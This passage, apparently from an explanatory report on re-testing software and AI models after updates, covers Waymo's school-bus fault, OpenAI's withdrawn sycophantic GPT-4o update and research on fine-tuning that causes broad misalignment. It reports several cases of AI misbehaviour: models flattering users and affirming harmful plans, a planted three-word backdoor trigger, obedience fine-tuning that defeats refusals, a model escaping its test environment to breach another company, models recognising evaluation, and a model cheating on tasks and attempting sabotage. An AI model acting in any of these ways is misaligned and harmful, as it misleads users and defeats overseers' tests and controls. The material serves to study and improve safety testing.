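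A perfect repair of the August fault would not have prevented this. An engineer who defines the fault as "the car moves off to avoid blocking the bus" could correctly report it fixed while cars were still passing school buses, which is what the school district cares about. A test of the fix therefore has to include the remote assistant and check that the car stays stopped until the bus withdraws its signals.

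In December, Waymo brought two cars to Austin for four hours of tests with seven school buses from different manufacturers. An official quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* said there were two or three more violations afterwards. Another district official, Pickford, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers who get a ticket tend not to reoffend, but "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket can't change how a Waymo drives until engineers release new software, which then changes every car that receives it.

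Waymo refused to suspend service during school-bus hours. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient. Waymo later told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement", and that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks. The crash figure covers all driving, so it doesn't measure how the cars behave near school buses.

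On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing, adds that NHTSA marked the total as confidential. If the total includes Austin's first 19 violations, more than 19 others must have followed the fix. However, the total may not include them, because the filing lists only eight citations from Austin.

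The fix may have made a difference even though most incidents happened after it, because the August release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo replaced it, and the period after the fix was much longer. The relevant measure is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each car had had.

Waymo replied to the new inquiry that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a violation produces a citation only if someone records and pursues it. Even after 1,000 encounters without a violation, the true violation rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

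### Testing the fix and testing for side effects

Engineers check whether a fault is gone by collecting the situations in which the old version failed and testing the new version on them. They also need to test it on situations that the old version handled well, to find out whether anything else broke. The fault itself shows which failures to collect, and there are fairly few of them. There is no clear limit to the situations that the old version handled well, so a team under pressure is likely to cut those tests first.

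In Waymo's case, such a search should begin with situations where a car needs to clear the way, because the update made that less important than waiting for a school bus. The cars might now be slower to clear the way when they should. Engineers could test whether a car still makes room for a school bus that has switched off its lights and needs to pull out, or for an ambulance behind the car while a bus is loading. Waymo reported "successful validation" of the hotfix but did not describe which situations it had tested.

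*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Moving off too early in front of a police officer resembles moving off too early beside a school bus, but the similarity doesn't show that the two faults share a cause or that the school-bus hotfix was connected to either recall. Engineers could investigate a connection by running the software versions from before and after the hotfix on the same scenes.

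### Replay, simulation, shadow running and staged release

Developers of driving software have several ways to make such comparisons before a new version controls every car.

In **replay**, engineers run the new software on sensor recordings from earlier drives. The scenes are real, and testing is fast because many computers can process different drives at once. But the recording doesn't change in response to what the new software does. If the old software drove past a bus and the new software would wait, the recording still shows the view from a moving car, not what the stopped car would see. Replay can therefore confirm that the new software responds correctly at first, but not that it would keep waiting for a full minute. Statistical corrections can make up for some of this mismatch.

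Replay is better at finding new faults of this kind. If the recorded car waited correctly, the recording stays valid as long as the new software also waits, and the first command to drive off reveals the regression. Waymo might have caught the August fault by replaying earlier waits beside school buses, but it would have needed recordings from the spring. Few school buses run in summer and Austin's school year began only the day before the release, so a test set of the latest drives would have contained hardly any such waits.

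A **simulation** also calculates how the other road users move, so the scene can continue whatever the new software does. Engineers can make the bus wait for two minutes or have a child run back for a dropped bag, and repeat the scene with hundreds of small variations. This lets them test rare and dangerous events without putting anyone at risk. But the simulator contains only what they thought to include. The failure of 12 January never occurs, for example, if the simulated remote assistant always answers correctly. If the simulated lights all flash alike, engineers cannot tell whether the software recognises the lights of a different make of bus. Waymo told The Independent that its work with the Austin district included collecting data on various light patterns. A simulation on an office computer would also have missed Tesla's fault, because the computer has no chip that wakes from Sentry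 Mode.

In **shadow running**, the new software computes decisions from live sensor data in cars on the road, while the old version drives. The car records where the two disagree, and engineers review those cases. If the August release had run this way while the old version kept the car waiting properly for a bus, it would have produced a command to move off with the stop arm still out, and the engineers would have learned of the fault without any car passing a bus.

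The method can cover far more real traffic than a team of test drivers, including current roadworks and weather. But when the two versions disagree, a person or another program has to judge which is right. The car also follows the old software's decisions, which creates the same difficulty as in replay. Once the old version has driven past the bus, the test can no longer show that the new one would have waited. Running both versions takes spare computing power, and the shadow copy may not use all the components it will later depend on. Tesla could have caught its fault this way only if the test had included the new communication between the chips, which is hard to run alongside the old one.

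In a **staged release**, the new software controls only a few cars at first. This is the only one of the four methods that shows how the whole system behaves, including its hardware, its remote assistants and other drivers' reactions, but people on the road bear the risk. Whether a small release reveals a fault depends on how often the fault appears. Tesla received about one report for every 300 cars in two days. If it had started with 1,000 cars instead of more than 11,000, it would still have had about a 96% chance of receiving at least one report in that time. The early-access group was itself a stage, and it kept the fault from reaching the rest of Tesla's customers.

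A rarer fault can go unseen in the early stages of a release. At 1.5 violations a week across Austin, a release to a tenth of the cars there would have produced about 0.15 a week, and the chance of seeing none in two weeks would have been about 74%. Waymo's first known case came only after the August release had reached most of the fleet. A slower release would have helped, as would sending the first updated cars past schools at the right hours, with a person on board to brake.

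A staged release also allows a fair comparison of the old and new software while both are in use. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo ran both versions in the same cities during the same school weeks. Waymo owns all the cars and knows which software each one was running, so it could compare how often each version passed the stopped buses it encountered.

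## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the language model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version had passed its release checks, but it flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Waymo's engineers could at least recognize a failure, because Texas law specifies when a driver must stop for a school bus, but nobody had written down such a limit for the way ChatGPT talks to people.

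The usual term for this behaviour is sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Besides complimenting users, the new version agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

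### From release to rollback

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and was short; the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, which reminded him of the post-mortems that engineers write after an outage. Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from the second account.

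OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. The company had expected the change to be subtle and made no effort to announce it. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they reduced the flattery by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

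At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Rolling back the update stopped the new behaviour, but the older version was sycophantic too. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, cites press reports of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and notes that this had been happening for some time before the update made it much worse.

### How training came to reward flattery

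OpenAI had already released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. For each update, it trained the model on examples of ideal answers and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

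The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so the new signal probably increased the sycophancy further.

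A made-up example shows how this can happen. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes a candid answer and a flattering one. The candid answer gets 8 points from the primary signal and 4 from the thumbs signal, while the flattering one gets 5 and 9.

| Weight of the thumbs signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
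| 40% | 6.4 | 6.6 |

At 20% the candid answer still scores well above the flattering one, so an engineer who tried that change alone would see little harm in it. The ranking reverses at 37.5%. If another change then reduces the primary signal's share a little further, training starts to favour flattery, though neither change would have done this alone. This fits OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial individually.

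The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. Neither account gives the actual weights or describes an experiment in which engineers removed one change at a time, the obvious way to confirm the explanation. The evidence on memory is even weaker, since OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### What the release checks showed

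OpenAI tested many of the adjustments separately, combined them into one model, and then evaluated the combined model, which was the one it released. The problem was that these tests had gaps in what they covered.

**Offline evaluations** run a model on fixed sets of prompts and score the answers. OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the sets used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the release process did not yet include that work.

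Expert testers talked to the model in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had listed it as something to look for in these sessions. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

**Safety evaluations** could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. They also covered answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. OpenAI gives no results for this update, but it says that a model goes through safety checks before any users try it, so the April version presumably passed. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, though it used those tests more to follow overall progress than to stop a launch. Models that might be at the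 frontier of capability went through further checks on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but these didn't cover flattery either.

In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new version.

That last result deserved less weight than it got. OpenAI had used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to judge it. A model trained to earn approval will tend to earn it in a trial, whether or not its answers have improved. A short trial also reveals little about how months of agreement affect someone, and OpenAI admitted in its first account that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. With cars, a small staged release may miss a rare fault, but here the fault probably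 appeared often and was scored as a success.

### The testers' judgement against the numbers

OpenAI then had to weigh good metrics against the unease of some of its testers. It released the update and later called the decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI's decision to release the update was less foolish than it looks in hindsight, because "slightly off" is hard to act on. Testers have their own tastes, and a change of style can feel wrong for a week just because it is new. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers objected to this update or how often they had objected to earlier ones. Their unease was strong evidence if they had approved all the earlier updates, but weak evidence if they had been uneasy about every one. A company that records such objections and what happened after each release can work out how much to trust them.

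Instead of releasing the update or withholding it indefinitely, OpenAI could also have turned the vague complaint into a test. Suppose engineers collect 200 messages in which someone describes a bad plan or a false belief. The old and new versions of the model answer all of them, and reviewers who don't know which version wrote each answer mark those that endorse the plan or belief. If they mark 20 answers from the old version and 50 from the new one, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A small team could do this in a day or two. The reviewers would need clear instructions, since they may enjoy flattery too.

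Such a test requires somebody to suspect sycophancy first. Testers who do not know what has changed can still compare the two versions' answers to ordinary messages and describe the differences, without a list of correct answers. In this case they might well have noticed that the new model had started praising everything, though they would still have had to decide whether that mattered.

Regression tests only detect changes in properties that somebody chose to measure. GPT-4o's restraint before April depended on the balance between reward signals, but nobody measured that restraint, so no test could fail when the balance shifted. Adding more mathematics or coding questions to the existing suite would not have made it any more likely to catch the fault.

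According to OpenAI, people had also begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier. This drift in use made the test suite out of date before anyone changed the model. An agreeable tone can do much more damage when a user is deciding whether to stop taking medication than in a conversation about spreadsheets.

### The reviews that now apply to an update

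After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

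OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is the company's most recent general description of its reviews and divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and public release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Before staff can use a model outside its sealed research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily other systems can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of earlier coding work. Before public release, OpenAI runs further evaluations and publishes a report called a system card, and outsiders test the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the alerts that its monitoring raised while staff were using the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine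 the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

OpenAI tightened these rules after one of its research models escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The rules mainly target models that escape control and people who misuse models. Staff use may reveal a change in personality, but employees who use a model to write code don't represent people who turn to it for comfort. Flattery is also unlikely to count as a systemic risk under the company's Frontier Governance Framework, because its harm is spread across many separate conversations. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the definition as a scenario in which a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.

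The reports on individual updates are more informative about ordinary re-testing. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site now lists separate cards or addenda for updates to existing models, which is an improvement on releasing them unannounced. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers a ChatGPT update of 6 August 2026. OpenAI repeated its tests for disallowed content, resistance to manipulation, medical answers and invented facts, and reassessed the model's biological and cyber capabilities. The card also distinguishes the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol from the July version, which stayed in use under the same name in OpenAI's coding tool.

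Some of the card's comparisons are less useful for finding regressions. It compares the new version's medical scores with those of the original GPT-5.5 Instant, although ChatGPT's previous model was a version of GPT-5.5 Instant that had been updated in May and June. The comparison shows that the new version is better than a model from several months earlier, but not whether it is better than the one it replaced.

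The card does include results for every version on simulated conversations about mental health. The rates below are the share of the model's replies that broke OpenAI's policies. They are much higher than in normal use because the conversations are deliberately difficult.

| Version | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.6% | 1.3% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.4% | 3.5% | 16.1% |
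| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.9% | 1.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.9% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 1.9% | 3.9% | 9.9% |

The rate for self-harm tripled between June and August, and OpenAI called this regression statistically significant. It released the model anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies on these subjects. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two results differed.

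As in April 2025, OpenAI gave a live trial more weight than a warning from another check. In 2026, however, it had measured the property in question in both the trial and the other check, and it published the bad result, so outsiders can argue about it. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ChatGPT's traffic, and the card doesn't give the number in the trial. Without that number, "no increase observed" could mean that the model was safe in practice or that the trial was too small to tell.

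Re-testing has also led OpenAI to change two new models before release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that the models had become easier to talk into breaking their rules. OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

### Later measurements of sycophancy

By August 2025 OpenAI had a sycophancy test, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results from it, which Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes. On a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad reply, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

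These improvements are large, and the live results agree with the offline ones. But OpenAI was measuring its own product, and it compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, a version either released after the rollback or restored by it. The results therefore can't show whether the new test would have stopped the April update. OpenAI could find out by running the test on the withdrawn version, a known failure. If that version scored well, the test would need more work.

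Mowshowitz has a different worry, that training against a sycophancy score may teach a model to flatter in ways people don't notice. He thinks this would be more dangerous in the long run, though he accepts that getting rid of crude flattery was a big improvement. If the graders don't notice subtle flattery either, the score will keep falling while the problem remains. Any such test also needs care because, according to the GPT-6.2 report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated.

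OpenAI's published sycophancy results are hard to follow after GPT-5. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports on an October 2025 update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, that cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65 to 80%. Emotional reliance, which was only a research topic in April 2025, is now a regular release test. But the August 2026 card has no section on sycophancy, and neither do the chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI may well still test for sycophancy before each release without publishing the scores. Until it publishes them for successive versions, outsiders can see that ChatGPT became less sycophantic between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but not whether later updates have reversed some of that improvement.

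## Fine-tuning that changed behaviour outside its task

In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT to adjust its personality, and the update made it more flattering than OpenAI intended. Customers who fine-tune a language model usually have a narrower aim, such as answering questions about insurance, and don't expect its behaviour elsewhere to change. Since 2023 researchers have found several ways in which fine-tuning for one task can change a model's behaviour outside it.

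### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for help with crime and other harm. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether a model still refuses after a customer fine-tunes it. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of prohibited use. They had another model, GPT-4, rate every reply from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and counted the share that scored 5.

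They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on public datasets that developers commonly use to improve instruction-following. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of reply to 31.8% of the 330 instructions, up from 5.5%. Fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset raised its rate from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2 had complied with almost none of the instructions beforehand, and its rate rose to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly.

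Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, but did not establish which is right. The model may forget its earlier safety training, or training it to be helpful may work against training it to refuse. The damage also varied by kind of request. Requests about malware and fraud, for instance, got through more easily than most, so a short test covering only a few kinds could have missed much of the damage.

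The fine-tuned models stayed competent at ordinary tasks, so an accuracy check would have missed the change, but repeating the refusal test would have revealed it immediately.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found a change that a refusal test can miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with a reply whose code contained a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. When they then asked the model about matters unrelated to programming, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training data, according to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional misalignment*. Betley and colleagues used the term emergent misalignment to mean that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many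 other kinds.

Two control datasets helped to narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that giving such code to an unsuspecting user implies malicious intent, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it does not.

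The test questions were open-ended, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. In the best-known result, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that this figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Dubiński and colleagues report a rate of 0% for unmodified GPT-4o on the eight questions.

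Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with a wider range of tests. Higher scores are better in every row below.

| Test | Unmodified GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Answering factual questions truthfully | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Avoiding deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Completing 240 neutral sentences | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
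| Answering the eight open-ended questions | not given | 95.7% | 84.1% |

Refusals fell by less than one percentage point, while truthfulness fell by 12 points from the unmodified model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that affected models can still refuse direct harmful requests. A refusal test checks whether a model will help a malicious user, so it can miss harmful answers to innocent users, like those given here. OpenAI's safety evaluations had a similar gap in April 2025.

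A check that the programs ran correctly would probably have passed too, though a scan for security holes would have failed.

The result also depends on which open-ended questions are asked. When asked for its one wish, the model scored 66% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 98% after fine-tuning on secure code, but on a question about a user's husband the two scores were two points apart. Dubiński and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of eight questions, and 7.5% of the answers were misaligned. If every question were equally likely to produce a misaligned answer, a tester who asked each one once would have about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.925⁸ ≈ 0.54).

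### Changes that appear only with a trigger

Sampling more answers does not help reveal bad behaviour that depends on something missing from the test. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, each request ending in the same three made-up words, and 100 examples of ordinary safe behaviour. The fine-tuned model gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of the 330 test instructions, close to the original model's 1.8%. With the three words added to the instructions, the rate was 63.3%.

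A tester who didn't know the words would have had almost no chance of finding them. Even a list of 10,000 known words allows a trillion three-word sequences, and these words would not have been on the list.

Qi and colleagues planted that trigger deliberately, but triggers can also arise by accident. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the control dataset in which users ask for insecure code for teaching, and found almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, an earlier model, the figure was only 0.3%.

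In another experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes. A fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The table shows which re-tests would have caught the change in each experiment.

| Fine-tuning data | Task accuracy | Refusal test | Open-ended questions |
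|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (Qi and colleagues) | No | Yes | Not tried |
| Insecure code (Betley and colleagues) | Only if it included a security scan | Barely | Yes |
| Harmful requests with three added words (Qi and colleagues) | Probably not | Only with the words | Not tried |
| Insecure code for teaching, GPT-4.1 (Dubiński and colleagues) | Probably not | Not tried | Only with a classroom setting |
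| One-fifth poisonous fish recipes (Dubiński and colleagues) | Only if it checked fish recipes for poison | Not tried | Only with a fish or sea theme |

Accidental triggers are easier to look for than planted ones because they resemble the training data. A tester who has that data can rewrite the standard questions to match its topics and format. Customers who buy an already fine-tuned model usually can't do this, so they have good reason to ask the supplier for a sample of the data.

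### Why a narrow lesson spreads

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, offers a more specific explanation than shared weights alone for why training a model on bad code can lead it to praise Nazis. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, to find which patterns grew stronger when GPT-4o learned to give bad advice.

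One of these patterns, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", is most active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in unmodified GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a villainous one because that is one way to make such advice more likely. The character's other habits then become more likely too.

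Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models. Strengthening single patterns produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had behaved well. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

This doesn't explain why training on insecure code also changes the model's other behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo et al. (2026) found that a model can learn the narrow solution, writing insecure code and changing nothing else, but that the broad solution fits the training data better and withstands disturbance better. They obtained the narrow solution by penalising departures from the original model's behaviour during training, much as other researchers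 do to reduce negative flips.

The persona explanation has good support because researchers could turn the behaviour up and down, but it doesn't let anyone reliably predict which fine-tuned model will go wrong. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the original model's internal activity on a test question helped predict how well the fine-tuned model would score on it. If this holds up, testers could use that activity to pick revealing questions before fine-tuning begins.

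### Replications and failures to replicate

Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect answers made GPT-4o misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and reviewers are more likely to overlook them. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers on other subjects 27 to 35% of the time.

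Fine-tuning on insecure code has a less consistent effect. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 openly available models on it, nearly all of them twice, with different random seeds. Only two models became misaligned in both runs. Three others became misaligned in only one, although the data and training method were the same. If a model shows no misalignment after one run, that is therefore weak evidence about the next, and a team that repeats a fine-tuning job needs to test the new model as well.

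Both of the consistently affected models had more than 200 billion weights. Larger models tended to be affected more, but this trend is based on very few large models. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned by the same measure. That result is partly unsurprising, because questions about human safety are close to what the models had just learned to get wrong.

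*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models, by Dickson, that found rates well under 1%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. Some recent models also seem to resist it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found that susceptibility varied widely and that Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. The two newest models were the least affected, but the trend did not hold among the other six.

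These results make it hard to say how common emergent misalignment is. The variation is a reason for anyone with a fine-tuned model to test it rather than rely on an average across other people's models.

### Repairs and what they leave behind

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model again on good data. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, using about 120 examples of secure code. Only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

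In *An Emergent Mirage*, models also seemed to recover almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in the length of the training replies. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then repair them.

Dubiński and colleagues tested a more thorough repair, using 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When it was instructed to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembles the original training data, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

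Mixing good data with the bad from the start was less successful. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations. On the standard questions, less than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. With the Python format, the rate was 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Testing with the standard questions alone would have suggested that dilution had solved the problem.

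Another approach, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples. The model should then learn to behave badly only when told to. This approach reduces misalignment on standard tests, but the instruction can become a trigger for the bad behaviour. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without any instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With the training instruction they nearly always did, and in some models even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, had this effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* describes a refinement that produced less misalignment in two experiments with harmful advice. The refinement requires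 developers to sort safe training examples from unsafe ones, and works less well when they mistake unsafe examples for safe ones.

Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training earlier. They tested each model every few steps and kept the last version that was not measurably worse than one trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, this version had already learned at least 90% of the task. When models were trained on medical advice, misalignment appeared too early for this to work. Each test used only 720 answers, so it could have missed rare failures.

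OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the finished model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o's training early. Instead, they reduced the size of the training steps to 3% of the default, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

### Screening the data and testing the model

Many of these problems began with bad training data, but checking the data before fine-tuning catches only some of them. A security scan would have flagged the insecure code. GPT-4 flagged all 100 of the openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used in one attack, though OpenAI's own filter at the time blocked none of them.

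Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful. The examples taught the model that it was an "absolutely obedient agent" and had it carry out innocent requests, such as writing something funny about cats. None of the screening tools the researchers tried flagged these examples. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of reply to 87.3% of the test instructions, up from none. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset also weakened refusals, though nobody intended it to.

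Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, if another model with that trait and the same starting weights wrote the data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that data with little effect on its own can do harm when combined with clean data. An example's effect depends on the starting model and the other examples, and a reviewer can't see either interaction by reading the data alone. Screening the data is still worthwhile, partly because it shows testers which topics and formats to try, but it can't replace tests of the finished model.

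Testers can also look inside the model. Wang and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" pattern became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model gave no misaligned answers to their test questions. This could serve as an early warning, but testers would need access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a closed model don't have. The researchers also knew in advance what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for.

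### How close the experiments come to ordinary use

Qi and colleagues' experiments with Alpaca and Dolly most closely resemble customers' fine-tuning, because they used ordinary data and the recommended settings. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the rates they measured are weak evidence about current models. The general warning still applies, since a company that wants a more obliging assistant may train on very similar data.

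The insecure-code experiment is much less like ordinary use. A company would rarely collect 6,000 examples that are all wrong in the same way, and one that did would have a serious problem with its code even if the model's other behaviour didn't change. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people instead of a model, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

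Data that is only partly bad is more plausible. A clinic might fine-tune a model on old advice, some of it outdated or mistaken. Wang and colleagues found misalignment when a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code, three quarters of the data had to be bad. But they measured this with questions that contained no trigger, and the experiments with Python formatting suggest that such questions can miss a lot of misalignment.

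Training models by rewarding success on a task carries a related risk. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who worked on the original study, describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks. When the researchers then used the model for safety research on a real codebase, it attempted sabotage. This experiment was also deliberate, but models can learn to cheat on automatically graded tasks during normal training.

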